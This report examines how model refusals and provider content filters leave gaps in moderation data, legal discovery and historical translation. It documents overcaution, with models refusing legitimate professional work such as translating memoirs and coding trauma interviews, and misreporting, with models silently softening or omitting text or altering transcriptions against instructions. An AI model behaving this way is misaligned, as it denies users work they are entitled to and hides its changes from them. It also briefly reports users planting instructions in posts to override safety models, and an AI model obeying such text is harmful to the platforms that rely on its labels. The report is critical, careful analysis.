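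A language model, Phi-4, identified both the refusals and the targets. On a sample of 200 outputs, it agreed with one human annotator about refusals 83.5% of the time, so the smaller differences between targets may not be reliable. The models tested were also fairly old and included GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1.

Refusal rates also varied by language. Gemma 2 refused more than 40% of the Spanish posts, while GPT-4o mini refused only 0.44% of the Chinese ones. The posts came from different collections, so language may not be the only cause. If a global platform compares hate across countries, part of the difference it finds may come from the model. The team cut refusals of English posts from 11.8% to 1.1% by routing them through another language, but refusals were probably lower in that language because the model was worse at recognizing harmful text in it. Translating a post twice can also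 change its meaning, which is a serious flaw in training data meant to preserve it.

### What happens to the gaps

A filter outside the model can create the same kind of gap. In *Code as a Weapon*, Young and Moody (2026) had five models label each of 6,675 requests for malicious software or harmful information as asking for either a working program or an explanation. The models didn't have to fulfill the requests.

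Four of the models labeled everything. The fifth, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, ran on an outside company's servers, which returned errors for 123 requests, even after repeated attempts. A harmless test message went through. Young and Moody concluded that the hosting company's filter was rejecting the requests before they reached the model.

Of the 123 rejected requests, 115 came from a single collection of 520 explicitly harmful requests, so the rejections were far from a random sample. The filter rejected 1.8% of requests overall, but 22% of that collection and 0.1% of everything else.

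Using five models limited the damage, because any three matching labels settled a case, and only four requests remained undecided. Young and Moody write that none of these involved a rejected request, but their own table of votes shows that all four did. In each case the other models split two against two, and the missing vote would have broken the tie. The study still shows a good way to handle failures. The researchers retried each one, which cleared eight temporary errors, and recorded the rest as missing instead of guessing a label.

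Other researchers remove refused items before analysis. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to draft or improve posts on subjects such as abortion and gun control, and measured whether the models shifted the opinions in the posts. Some models refused posts with offensive content, and the team removed those cases "to avoid biasing our results".

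Removing refusals from the data prevents an apology from being scored as an opinion, but it can introduce a different bias. The remaining results describe only posts that the model edited. If it refused to edit the most hostile posts, the results don't show how it would have changed them.

The effect here is probably small, and we can calculate an upper limit from the refusal rates that Tsirtsis and colleagues published. They scored opinions from 0 to 1, so leaving out a share of the posts can move the average opinion by at most that share. For eight of the nine models, the limit is below 0.02. For gpt-oss-20b, which refused 8.9% of the posts in one collection, it is about 0.09, enough to matter when the shifts under study are small.

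Keeping refusals in the data can be just as misleading if the scoring method treats them as ordinary answers. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) examined automated measures of bias in models' responses about different groups. Most of the measures that could detect bias rated a refusal as free of bias. With one automated judge, including refusals lowered the ratio between the groups' bias scores from 6.19 to 4.88. The group that the model refused more often therefore seemed to be treated more fairly, although more frequent refusal is itself unequal treatment.

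A moderation team should therefore record refusals as a separate category and report how many fall under each policy, language and target group. A single overall refusal rate would have hidden the problem in all of these studies except the one by Sun and colleagues, where the problem was large enough to show in the total.

### Models that apply the customer's own policy

General-purpose models learn their developer's rules about what to refuse, which may conflict with a moderator's instructions. Some newer models are built for the narrower task of judging content against a policy the customer writes.

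OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two such models, which anyone can download. They work as follows:

1. The platform writes a policy that defines each label and its exceptions.
2. Its software sends the model the policy together with a post.
3. The model reasons about how the policy applies to the post.
4. It returns a label and its reasoning, which a moderator can read.
5. If the labels are wrong, the platform rewrites the policy and tries again, without retraining the model.

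A conventional classifier learns from thousands of labeled examples rather than from the policy itself, so the platform has to retrain it when the rules change. A game forum could use the newer kind of model, which takes the policy as input, to find posts about cheating, a category that no general safety filter covers.

A written policy may also cause fewer problems with safeguards than the prompt of 300 hateful examples discussed earlier, which can look like an attack. It can also be about as accurate. When Majumdar and colleagues compared the two approaches on general-purpose models, the best results were almost equal, but using examples cost about three times as much with the commercial models.

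In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the models had to apply several policies to each text, and an answer counted as correct only if every label was right. The larger model was correct 46.3% of the time, the smaller one 43.6%, the much bigger GPT-5 43.2%, and OpenAI's internal tool, Safety Reasoner, 52.2%.

These scores make the models look less accurate than they are. With five policies and independent errors, a model that was right 86% of the time on each policy would get all five right only about 47% of the time. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so the accuracy on a single policy is unknown. OpenAI also doesn't report how often the models decline to label a text, which a moderator would need to know to judge whether the models solve the problem of missing data.

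OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than its models. Those models are also slow and expensive to run on everything a platform publishes. For its own services, OpenAI runs small classifiers first and uses Safety Reasoner only on what they flag, so anything they miss never reaches the better model.

Users may also try to manipulate the label by including instructions to the model in their posts. *SafePyramid* (2026), a test of models that follow supplied policies, puts the policy in the developer's instructions and the content in the user's message, which should help the model tell them apart. But in OpenAI's tests, the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard resisted user messages that tried to override its instructions only 51% of the time, compared with 64% for the model it was built from. OpenAI ran those tests in a chat setting,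 so the rate for moderation may differ.

Other companies now offer similar models. *Iris Content Guard* (2026), which compares moderation models, lists both Mistral's small Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard as models trained to apply a supplied policy. Not every safety model can do this. When Majumdar and colleagues tested a version of Meta's Llama Guard on random Bluesky posts, it did much worse than the general model it was based on, even with the full policy in its instructions.

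A good test is whether a model changes its decision when the policy changes. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tests this on images by showing a model the same picture under two policies that require opposite answers. A model that gives the same answer both times is applying its own standard of harm.

There is little evidence from platforms themselves. OpenAI names the chat platform Discord among the early testers of gpt-oss-safeguard, but its announcement includes no results from Discord. The closest substitute is the study by Majumdar and colleagues, who used real Bluesky posts but tested mostly general-purpose models. Two of the researchers labeled each post under Bluesky's policy, and a third settled disagreements.

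| System, on 1,000 random posts | Unsafe posts it caught | Its flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 with the full policy | 67% | 55% |
| Gemma 4 with the full policy | 67% | 42% |
| GPT-5.6 with the full policy | 58% | 31% |
| Bluesky's own system | 12% | 100% |

The models found far more unsafe posts than Bluesky's system did, but many of their flags were wrong. Only about 27 of the random posts were unsafe, so the percentages are rough. More detailed instructions roughly halved the number of posts the models flagged. A platform could reasonably use such a model to choose posts for human review, but at this level of accuracy it shouldn't let the model delete them.

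A platform can download gpt-oss-safeguard and run it on its own machines, where no outside provider can filter the posts. If the platform rents the model from a hosting company instead, that company may add its own filter, as happened to Young and Moody with a related model.

### Child sexual abuse material

The main obstacle to processing child sexual abuse material is criminal law, which a better model or policy doesn't remove. US federal law makes it a crime to knowingly possess, receive or distribute sexually explicit images of children. It has no general exception for research or for testing moderation tools. It does allow a narrow defense for someone who had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police.

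Uploading such an image to a rented model creates another copy and sends it to another company. A moderator who did this could be committing a crime, even if the purpose was only to get a label. The lawyer in the trafficking case faces similar limits. In a federal criminal case, the images must stay under the control of the government or the court. The defense can examine them at a government facility but can't load them into its own software.

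Online providers in the United States must report any apparent child sexual abuse material they learn of on their services to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes reports on to the police. The law doesn't require providers to search for the material, though many do. Since 2024, providers have also had to report child sex trafficking and the online enticement of children, and to keep the reported material for a year. Someone who uploads a prohibited file for a good reason may therefore be reported.

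Laws on text vary more between countries. The main US offenses concern images and usually do not cover written accounts of abuse, although obscenity law may apply. Canadian law also covers some written material. In the United Kingdom, it is a crime to possess a manual that gives advice on sexually abusing children. A text that a moderator can lawfully process in one country may be illegal to possess in another, and the provider's rules may forbid processing it anywhere.

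A few organizations can work with the images under specific legal arrangements, including the police, NCMEC and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, which finds such material online and has it removed. Platforms mostly depend on lists of digital fingerprints that these organizations compile from known images. Software compares each upload with the lists, so nobody has to show the image to a language model. A developer who wants to test a new classifier can ask an authorized organization to run it on its own premises and return only the scores.

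Testing whether a model can generate such images is a further problem because a successful test produces an illegal image. In November 2025 the UK government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers designate AI developers and child-protection organizations as authorized testers. Before running any such test, a developer should confirm that the provision is in force and that ministers have designated that developer. The proposal covers testing what models can produce, so it wouldn't let an ordinary moderation team upload existing images for labeling.

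A moderation team therefore has to keep these images out of its general-purpose models, and trying another provider won't fill the resulting gap in the data. The team can still record that an item existed, when it was found and that the platform reported it, without keeping a copy in the research data. The platform's totals will then include the item, even though no language model processed it.

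## Legal discovery: completeness and confidentiality

Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must give the other the documents relevant to the dispute. A moderation team can correct a skewed count by reading a sample of the posts that the model refused, but a lawyer who samples the refused documents can only estimate how many relevant ones are missing, and still has to hand them over.

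Junior lawyers used to review documents for discovery by reading boxes of paper. *When tools aren't enough* (Butler, 2026) traces how firms then added keyword searches, software that learned from labeled examples and, from about 2022, language models. Judges rarely care which tool a firm picks, but they may step in when its lawyers can't explain or defend the result. A serious flaw in the review can cast doubt on everything the firm has handed over.

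An omission is also harder to notice in discovery than in a chat. A model may sort a whole mailbox overnight, and people will never open most of the messages it doesn't mark as relevant. The other side has the strongest interest in a missing message but usually doesn't know it exists.

### Recall when some documents have no score

Recall is the share of the relevant documents that a search finds. Suppose 2,000 of the 50,000 messages in the trafficking case are relevant. The model fails to score 1,000 messages, and 300 of these are relevant. It finds 95% of the other 1,700 relevant messages.

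| Result | Messages | Of these, relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Marked relevant | 2,000 | 1,615 |
| Marked not relevant | 47,000 | 85 |
| No score | 1,000 | 300 |
| Total | 50,000 | 2,000 |

Overall recall is the recall on the scored documents multiplied by the share of relevant documents that got a score:

0.95 × (1,700 ÷ 2,000) = 0.81

If the lawyer measures recall only on the scored messages, the result will be 95%, although the true figure is 81%. Even a model that made no mistakes on the messages it scored would have a true recall of only 85%.

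The loss grows if the lawyer runs a keyword search first. If that search removed a tenth of the relevant messages and the other rates stayed the same, overall recall would be about 73%. Twigger warns about this effect of using one method after another in *The First Stipulated ESI Protocol For Generative AI Review*.

She notes that recall of 70% to 80% has generally counted as defensible, so 81% might satisfy a court. But accepting that level of recall makes most sense when the missing documents resemble the ones the search found. If the model skipped messages because they contained threats or descriptions of abuse, the 300 missing documents could include the strongest evidence in the case.

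### What review tools report when they fail

Relativity, a leading maker of document-review software, sells a tool called aiR Review that scores each document from 0 to 4 for relevance and quotes passages to support the score. A document that it can't analyze gets a score of −1 and an error message. Relativity's *Analyzing aiR Review results* lists the messages and states whether a second attempt may help:

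| Problem | Worth retrying? |
|---|---|
| The document's text is empty, too short or too long | No |
| The model's answer came back in a form the software couldn't read | Yes |
| A communication error or an unknown error occurred | Yes |
| The answer quotes text that the software can't find in the document | Yes |
| The answer has no quotation where one should appear | Yes |

As of September 2026, the list doesn't mention content filters or refusals, so it isn't evidence that a filter caused any of these errors. A firm with violent or sexual evidence could ask Relativity which message, if any, a blocked document would produce.

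When the software can't find a quotation in the source, it replaces the document's score with −1, even if the model had judged the document relevant and scored it a 4. Formatting usually causes the mismatch, and spreadsheets and PDF forms are the most likely to trigger it. If retrying doesn't help, Relativity recommends that a person review the document.

By default, Relativity treats documents with scores of 2 or more as relevant and those with lower scores as not relevant. Errors are scored −1, so a lawyer who exports the scores to a spreadsheet and sets aside everything below 2 would set aside the errors too. The tool's dashboard counts errors separately, and the lawyer can check that count before discarding anything.

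Relativity has a separate tool for finding confidential communications between lawyers and clients. Its *Calculate accuracy* advises users to leave errors out of that tool's accuracy figures and handle them in an "exception workflow". This fairly measures the model's judgment, but the resulting figures don't cover the whole collection.

Everlaw, a competitor, offers a tool that suggests labels for documents. Its *Recommended Workflow to Leverage Coding Suggestions for Review* tells users to check the tool's accuracy on a sample of documents "with suggestions". In the trafficking example, the sample would come from the 49,000 scored messages, and the check would again show about 95% accuracy. Users can search for documents without suggestions, but they have to remember to.

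A document can also get a label when the model has read only part of it. Everlaw analyzes only the first 200 to 300 pages of each document, depending on how much text they contain. If a suspect's chat history runs to 900 pages, the label will be based on no more than the first third. The file wouldn't appear in a list of failed documents, so the lawyer also needs to check for files over the limit.

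EDRM's *Document Content vs. Metadata in eDiscovery AI* (2025) warns that many newer generative tools keep such poor error logs that users can't be sure which files the AI analyzed.

### When a filter blocks the evidence

Meritt (2024) argues in *Streamlining sensitive content review* that content filters can block explicit testimony, even in an ordinary injury case. But the article is marketing from CaseMark, a company that sells AI summaries to lawyers. CaseMark advertises the product as unfiltered, and the article includes no measurements.

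Users in related professions have described such blocks on Microsoft's public question forum. In *How do teams handle Azure OpenAI content filters for contextual sensitive content*, B.B (January 2026) asked for help with a tool that summarizes meetings between support workers and their clients, including victims of crime. The developers had already set the filter to the lowest available level, but it could still block a summary when the transcript mentioned past abuse, assault or self-harm. A Microsoft moderator suggested checking the settings again and applying for permission to loosen them further.

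Bell (2026), a startup founder, reported in *Azure OpenAI API* that a filter blocked a prompt even though the team found nothing in it that seemed high-risk. The filter still blocked the prompt after they removed anything open to misreading. Microsoft turned down their request to loosen the filter because the startup was not a "managed" customer, meaning one with a Microsoft account team. Elhanafy (2025), in *Handling or Disabling Content Filters for Medical Use Case in Agents Service*, described a medical tool that had to recognize and respond to signs of self-harm. Some runs ended incomplete even with the self-harm filter at its least restrictive setting.

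These individual accounts show that filters can keep blocking professional work after a user has relaxed the settings. They can't establish how often this happens, because people whose transcripts go through have little reason to post. Lawyers' files contain similar material, such as victims' statements and police interview records. Bell's experience is also a reason not to rely on redaction, which in discovery would mean having the model judge an altered document.

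### Who may read a flagged message

A filter's flag can also put confidentiality at risk. In 2024, Legal Dive reported that Microsoft could keep prompts with hateful, sexual, violent or self-harm content for 30 days and have its employees review them. This troubled lawyers, who have a duty to keep clients' information confidential. Some learned of the policy late because the terms were spread across several linked documents.

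Under Microsoft's terms at the time, as quoted in eDiscovery Today's *Microsoft Employees Might Review* (2024), Azure OpenAI stored all prompts and answers for up to 30 days, but employees could open only those that the monitoring system had flagged. Of the lawyer's messages in the trafficking case, employees would have been most likely to see those containing the victims' accounts of abuse.

Only managed customers, which in practice meant large ones, could apply for an exemption. Legal Dive named four makers of legal software that had obtained one: Relativity, NetDocuments, Clearbrief and Macro. Much of the legal industry either didn't know about the policy or had failed to get the monitoring turned off. One lawyer complained that AI was supposed to help small firms compete with big ones. A small firm could still buy software from an exempt company, but it would need to confirm that the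 exemption covered its own documents.

According to the data and privacy terms that Microsoft last revised in October 2025, AI models now do most of this review, and the monitoring system doesn't store what they read. It still stores the prompts that employees review, and those employees need a manager's approval to open them. If the customer runs the model in the European Economic Area, the employees must be there too.

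The terms no longer include a 30-day figure, although an answer on Microsoft Q&A still gave one in February 2025. A firm that has to promise its client a deletion date should get that date from Microsoft in writing.

An exemption stops this storage and human review, but AI models may still check prompts and answers. If they find signs of severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft can restrict the customer's access or ask the customer to accept human review again. Evidence of trafficking could trigger this, as could translated propaganda, so an exempt firm might have to either let Microsoft's employees read the evidence or risk losing access in the middle of a case.

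According to Microsoft, exemptions remain limited to customers with a Microsoft account team or in an eligible program, and some advanced models may have stricter conditions. Customers must apply separately to loosen the content filter, so it may still block some of an exempt firm's prompts even though no employee can read them. An approved customer can check the exemption in the Azure portal, where the "ContentLogging" setting should read "false". If the setting doesn't appear, storage for abuse monitoring is still on.

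Microsoft promises not to train on customers' data, but the same terms allow its employees to read flagged prompts. Lawyers need to check whether a provider trains on customers' data and whether its employees can read prompts. They also need to check the terms for any feature still in preview, which may follow different privacy rules.

### What courts have required

Parties often agree at the start of a case on how they will search and exchange electronic documents, and a judge can turn the agreement into an order. In July 2026, a federal court in California approved an unusually detailed agreement in *James v. Cerebras*, a copyright case brought by authors against an AI company. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) reports that a party using AI to select documents must identify the types it excluded from the analysis, including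 documents "deemed incompatible with LLM processing". The party must also explain how it reviewed them instead.

That wording could cover a message that a filter blocks, but the other examples are technical, such as images, spreadsheets and badly scanned pages, and a lawyer can list those types of document in advance. Refusals and blocks appear one at a time during the review, so an agreement should name them if the parties want them covered.

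The *Cerebras* agreement also limits the elusion rate, the share of relevant documents among those the AI marked as not relevant. If the rate exceeds 3%, the parties must discuss it and take corrective steps. They estimate the rate from a random sample large enough to give a margin of error of two percentage points, about 2,400 documents for a large collection.

The trafficking mailbox would meet that limit, with an elusion rate of 85 ÷ 47,000, or 0.2%. Adding the unscored messages to the group would raise the rate only to 0.8%, because few messages in the mailbox are relevant. Even a model that found only 516 of the 2,000 relevant messages, and flagged no irrelevant ones, would stay within the 3% limit.

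The agreement also requires the parties to report recall, which would show the problem with such a model. But recall would show the gap left by the 1,000 unscored messages only if the calculation includes them.

As Twigger points out, the federal rules did not require the parties to accept these terms. A week before the judge approved them, another judge in the same district had refused to impose similar ones. In that case, *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, LinkedIn was using aiR Review to make the final decisions about relevance while people checked samples. The customers suing LinkedIn asked for the elusion estimates, the document error rate and the number of human reviewers, according to ACEDS's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026).

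Relativity defines its error rate as the share of documents that received errors, so the customers may have been asking how many documents the tool had failed to analyze. If 1% of the 204,444 documents in the review had received errors, about 2,000 would have had no valid score, though nothing in the decision suggests that this happened.

The judge gave two reasons for refusing. First, the parties' 2023 agreement required LinkedIn only to disclose that it was using software to screen documents, which it had done. Second, the customers hadn't pointed to a specific flaw in the results, and the size of the collection alone didn't count as one. *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, 2026) concludes that a party seeking such figures will typically need evidence that relevant material is missing.

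That test is hard to meet when only the other side has seen the documents. A party can sometimes meet it indirectly, for example by finding a reply that quotes a message the other side never handed over. Without such evidence, the error rate might be the only sign of a gap, but the party would have to find the gap before it could get the error rate.

ComplexDiscovery's *Federal Magistrate Judge Treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR Workflow as TAR* notes that *Schulte* doesn't bind other courts. A day after that decision entered the record, a third judge in the district ordered Uber to hand over a sample of documents marked not relevant, according to DISCO, a legal software company. That case, *FTC v. Uber*, involved older software that learns from labeled examples. The parties had no agreement on disclosure, and the government had challenged a specific result.

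None of the three orders concerned documents that a filter had blocked or a model had refused to process, and all three came from civil cases. In a US criminal case, prosecutors must disclose evidence that favors the defendant, so leaving a message unread could help convict an innocent person.

### A procedure a lawyer can defend

The *Cerebras* order leaves lawyers responsible for the accuracy and completeness of what they hand over, whatever software they use. Toal and colleagues attribute LinkedIn's success to the process around the tool, including sampling and validation. For files that may trigger refusals or blocks, a sound process would include the following steps:

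1. **Account for every document.** The numbers of scored, failed and deliberately excluded documents should add up to the number in the collection. In the example, 49,000 scored and 1,000 failed messages make 50,000.
2. **Log each failure.** The log should record the document's number, the exact error, the model version, the time and any later attempts. It should also list documents that the model read only in part. A pattern in the log may point to a filter, a damaged file type or, less often, documents that an opponent wrote to provoke refusals.
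3. **Retry temporary errors.** The lawyer should keep the original entry in the log even if the second attempt works, because it may help explain an inconsistent result later.
4. **Have people read the rest.** One person could read the 1,000 failed messages in a little over 13 hours, compared with about 670 for the whole mailbox. If the reader recognized all 300 relevant messages, recall would rise from 81% to 96%.
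5. **Measure recall on the whole collection.** The sample should include documents that failed, and relevant ones should count as missed unless a person has found them.
6. **Tell the other side.** Ideally, the agreement at the start of the case will set out what each side must report about failures.

The firm should share this reading among several people, since the failed messages could be the worst in the mailbox. It should not hand over all 1,000 messages unread. That would also bring recall to 96%, but it would disclose 700 irrelevant messages, perhaps including a victim's private correspondence or the client's letters to a lawyer. The *Cerebras* order preserves the legal protection of lawyer-client documents that a party hands over by mistake, but no order can restore a victim's privacy once the other side has read the messages.

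If there are too many failures for people to read them all, a random sample can show which groups contain relevant material. The lawyer could then read the groups with the most relevant material in full and explain the decision not to read the others. In the example, 30% of the failed messages are relevant, compared with 0.2% of those the model rejected, so a reviewer would find far more evidence in an hour of reading the failures.

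After *Schulte*, a lawyer may be able to withhold the error rate if the agreement doesn't require disclosure. Disclosing it early is probably still wise, because LinkedIn's openness about its method helped it defeat the challenge. Lawyers may hesitate to share their prompts, which two courts have protected as part of a litigant's preparation for a case. But a report on failures needn't include the prompts. It could state that the software returned no score for 1,000 of 50,000 messages, give the reasons recorded in the log, and add that two lawyers read all 1,000 and found 300 relevant.

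## Historical research on extremism: faithful wording and lawful possession

A lawyer in discovery may need only a rough translation to identify the messages that matter, but a historian of extremism often needs the exact words because they are the evidence. If a party newspaper stops calling its opponents "fools" and starts calling them "rats", it may be preparing readers to accept violence. A translation that uses "opponents" for both words hides this change.

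Suppose the newspaper uses a slur 40 times in one year and 120 times two years later. The later articles are more violent, so the model softens half of the later uses but only 10% of the earlier ones. The historian will count 36 uses and then 60, and will conclude that use of the slur rose by two thirds when it tripled.

Euphemisms also need careful translation. Nazi officials wrote "special treatment" when they meant killing. Translating this as "killing" makes the meaning clearer but removes the evidence that the writer was hiding something. The historian needs the literal phrase, with any explanation in a note.

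When a model softens a word, it usually doesn't mark the change. Human editors sometimes replace slurs too, but good ones tell the reader. *How to Handle Racial or Ethnic Slurs & Offensive Language in the Sources We Transcribe* (Brumfield, 2020) describes an edition of a Civil War notebook that replaces slurs with neutral words in square brackets and explains this in the preface. A project on Kentucky's Civil War governors keeps the slurs, partly because replacing them can make hateful writers look better than they were.

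*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) makes a similar argument about a set of language models trained only on Polish text from before 1918. The period's antisemitism was left in their output on the grounds that suppressing it would make the models less valuable for historical research.

### One sentence, four failures

Suppose a historian asks for a translation of an invented sentence from a 1930s newspaper.

| Result | What the historian gets |
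|---|---|
| Faithful translation | "We cleared the rats out of Mill Street on Tuesday, and nobody will miss them." |
| Refusal | "I can't translate this text." |
| Softening | "We moved the residents out of Mill Street on Tuesday, and few will miss them." |
| Added moral comment | The faithful sentence, then "Comparing people to animals is harmful." |
| Omission | "We cleared the rats out of Mill Street on Tuesday." |

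The model's comment is easy to delete from one sentence, but in a collection of 10,000 articles, a later search for "harmful" might count the model's words as the newspaper's. The softened version makes an attack sound something like a relocation, and the version with the omission still reads as a complete sentence.

### Nearly a quarter of a memoir

Few researchers have measured these failures on historical sources. Besides COVER's tests on religious texts, the most direct evidence comes from *LLMs for Translation* (Tekgürler, 2025), which tested Gemini 1.5 Pro on translating the memoirs of Osman Agha, an Ottoman prisoner of war in Austria in the late 1600s. Gemini received 755 sentences one at a time. It left 208 untranslated on the first attempt and 174, or 23%, after a second. With a German version of the same book, 19% of the sentences stayed untranslated, so the rarity of Ottoman Turkish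 was probably not the main cause.

Google's filter rated the sentences for hate speech, harassment, dangerous content and sexual content. Three quarters of the blocked Ottoman sentences were flagged for harassment. One sentence was flagged in all four categories. In it, Osman's captor beats him and sends him to a blacksmith's workshop to be shackled. The sexual flag probably came from *kerhâne*, which meant a workplace in Ottoman Turkish but means a brothel today. When Tekgürler turned the adjustable safety settings off, Gemini correctly translated the word as "forge".

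Gemini still blocked some text with the settings off. It didn't translate a passage that described a fifteen-year-old girl in sexual terms, or a test sentence in which a fifteen-year-old said she had been sexually assaulted, although the test sentence contained no sexual description. A historian or lawyer working with victims' statements could lose the sentences that record the crime.

Flags for sexual content clustered where Osman describes his relationship with a noblewoman, so a reader of the incomplete translation would lose much of that episode. Tekgürler warns that such gaps are easy to miss when software moves on to the next sentence after an error.

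Gemini 1.5 Pro is several generations old, and comparable figures for Nazi, colonial or slavery records are hard to find. Waddington and de Blacquiere-Clarkson report in *The humanities must have a role in overseeing AI ‘censorship’* that Gemini Advanced stopped partway through digitizing a Nazi document. They also describe an AI system that flagged "genocide" on a poster for a genocide studies conference and suggested "G Studies" instead. These anecdotes don't show how often such things happen.

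Whether a model will translate a text can also depend on the target language and the type of model. In tests for *MultiSlav* (2025), an English sentence about an exploding apartment was translated into Polish but triggered a content filter when the target language was Czech. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) found that a version of Llama 3 fine-tuned for translation refused toxic text less often than the ordinary version in every language tested. A historian who gets many refusals from a chat model could try a translation model before rewording the request.

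### Coding testimony and propaganda

Historians also use models to label passages by theme, which is called coding. The closest measurement of how often models refuse this kind of work comes from public health. *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues, 2026) tested two small Llama models on interviews with 21 Black men who had survived gun violence. On average, the models refused 44% of requests, even though the prompts explained the research purpose. One racial slur almost guaranteed a refusal, although the speakers weren't using it as an insult.

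The refusal rate barely correlated with how many of the human coders' themes the models found, and the best runs found all 11 main themes. A historian who checked only for the expected themes could therefore miss that much of the testimony had gone unread. The models date from 2024, and larger ones may refuse less.

Models can also misjudge material that they do label. *Beyond the pale* (2026) used several models to look for extremist texts in data used to train language models. A researcher read the flagged texts closely three times, on different days, and found that every model had flagged some that weren't extremist. None of the models returned any jihadist narratives. Reading only the flagged texts can't show whether the data contained none or the models missed them, so a historian should also read a sample of what the model rejected.

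Coded language makes this harder. *IYKYK* (2025) tested seven models on posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, and from a misogynist forum called Incels. The best scores for identifying in-group language were 64.4% and 80.0% on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed terms and false alarms. Even when a model doesn't refuse the task, it can label a threat as small talk because it doesn't recognize a code word.

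When a model and a human coder disagree, either may be wrong. *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history* (2026) checks such cases against the source, reading the passage in the wider context that the model often wasn't given.

Summaries raise a related problem. In *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026), models wrote accounts of 500 contested historical events. Their most common failure was to leave out or soften the worst facts while sounding authoritative. The failure rates don't apply to translation, because the models were writing their own accounts. But a historian who asks for a summary of an archive gives the model similar freedom to choose what to include.

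### Transcriptions that read too well

A scanned page has to be turned into text before a model can translate it. In *When Low CER is Not Enough*, Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026) tested 18 setups on 175 pages from the archives of Uruguay's military dictatorship. They measured the character error rate (CER), which is roughly the share of characters that someone would have to change to correct the text. The best model had a median CER of 1.72%, compared with 5.74% for the best conventional program.

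But the models' mistakes were harder to spot. Models corrected the original spelling, added people to lists of names and replaced one person's name with another's. Many of the replaced words were clearly legible in the scan. Some models made corrections or invented missing text even though the standard prompt prohibited both.

Such changes barely affect the error rate. If a model replaces one ten-letter name on a page of 2,000 characters, the rate rises by at most 0.5 percentage points, yet the page may now name the wrong victim. The median also doesn't reflect severe errors on a few pages, which raised the mean to 11.17% for the model with the 1.72% median.

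AI models are quickly getting better at transcribing handwriting. American University's *Gemini as Transcriber?* cites a test on English documents from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, in which word errors fell from 11% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 4% with Gemini 3 Pro. Generative History's *Gemini 3 Solves Handwriting Recognition and it’s a Bitter Lesson* reports that most of the remaining errors came from the model "fixing" the original punctuation, capitals and spelling.

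A model can change a source's wording even when no safeguard is involved. Models learn to produce likely text, so they may replace a misspelled word or an unusual name with a more common one. A historian who finds a changed word therefore can't assume that the model was avoiding something offensive.

### HaloGuard's second check

The developers of a safety classifier had to solve a similar problem with translation. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes how the company Astroware translated harmful and harmless requests from English into 46 other languages to train the classifier. A softened translation would have taught it that a mild request was dangerous. The process had four main steps:

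1. A model identified the tone and register of the English text, then translated it with instructions to keep them and not to improve the text.
2. A program compared the meaning of each result with 16 typical refusal phrases and discarded close matches. Astroware added this step after a refusal in Swahili got past a search for English keywords.
3. Another filter removed translations that had collapsed into repetition.
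4. For harmful requests, a second model compared the translation with the English and rejected it if it softened, sanitized, hedged or summarized the request.

Astroware doesn't report how many translations the last step rejected, so its work doesn't show how often translations were softened. It does report that models typically refused 5% to 20% of the harmful requests, depending on the language.

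The second model could also be badly wrong. In a test on Amharic, it rejected 29 of 30 translations that other checks, including manual review, had found accurate. Astroware turned the step off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba. A historian working in a language that models handle poorly should test a checker like this on translations known to be accurate.

Even when the checker works, its standard is looser than a historian's. It checks for changes in what is being requested, so it might accept "pests" as a substitute for "rats". It also skips harmless texts, because a softened harmless request is still harmless. A text that uses a bureaucratic euphemism for murder could easily be classed as harmless and skipped.

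### Testing a translation

Standard tests of toxicity in translation may miss softened wording. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), for example, flags a translation only when it is more toxic than the source. Historians can use three other checks, though each misses some errors.

A person can transcribe or translate a random sample and compare it with the model's version. This can reveal every kind of failure in the table above, but the sample may not include rare ones. If the model softens 1% of sentences, a sample of 100 sentences has a 63% chance of containing at least one softened sentence, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. It makes sense to add passages with known slurs or descriptions of violence, and to report their results separately.

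Back-translation means having another system translate the output back into the original language for comparison with the source. In the Mill Street example, "residents" would not be translated back as "rats", and half of the sentence would still be missing. But the second system may also soften text, or it may restore the wording of a famous speech from its training data and so hide the first system's mistake. Harmless synonyms will cause false alarms.

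The easiest check is to count sensitive terms in the source and the output. If the word for "rats" appears 40 times in the original and its English equivalents appear 31 times in the output, at least nine uses need checking. The count doesn't cover terms that aren't on the list, and it stays the same if the model drops a term in one place and adds it in another. It also wouldn't reveal the omission in the table, because "rats" is still there. Numbering the sentences makes it possible to spot a missing sentence, but not a missing part of one.

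For scanned pages, the historian can run a conventional transcription program alongside the model and read the passages where the two transcripts differ. Gardella and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of system may fail in different places, though they haven't confirmed this.

### Holding terrorist material in the United Kingdom

A historian of recent extremism may also need a lawful reason to have the files. Under section 58 of the *Terrorism Act 2000*, it is an offense to collect, record or possess information likely to be useful to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism. A 2019 law extended the offense to viewing such material online, as the law firm Mills & Reeve told its education clients. Courts have read the section as covering practical help, such as bomb-making instructions, but not propaganda that only encourages violence. Possessing a 1930s newspaper is therefore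 unlikely to be an offense, but possessing files from a modern group's seized hard drive might be.

A person with a reasonable excuse has a defense. Since April 2019, the Act has named journalism and academic research as purposes that count. The list isn't exhaustive, so an independent historian could still argue that their excuse was reasonable. The Act says the defendant must "prove" the excuse, but under another section the defendant need only produce enough evidence to raise the defense, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

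In *The Queen v AY* (2010), the Court of Appeal held that a jury must decide whether an excuse is reasonable unless it plainly could not be. This protects researchers from a judge dismissing their explanation too early, but they could still face arrest and trial. *(Un)reasonable excuses* (Dinesson, 2022) argues that section 58 needs reform, including a broad defense for people with a lawful purpose.

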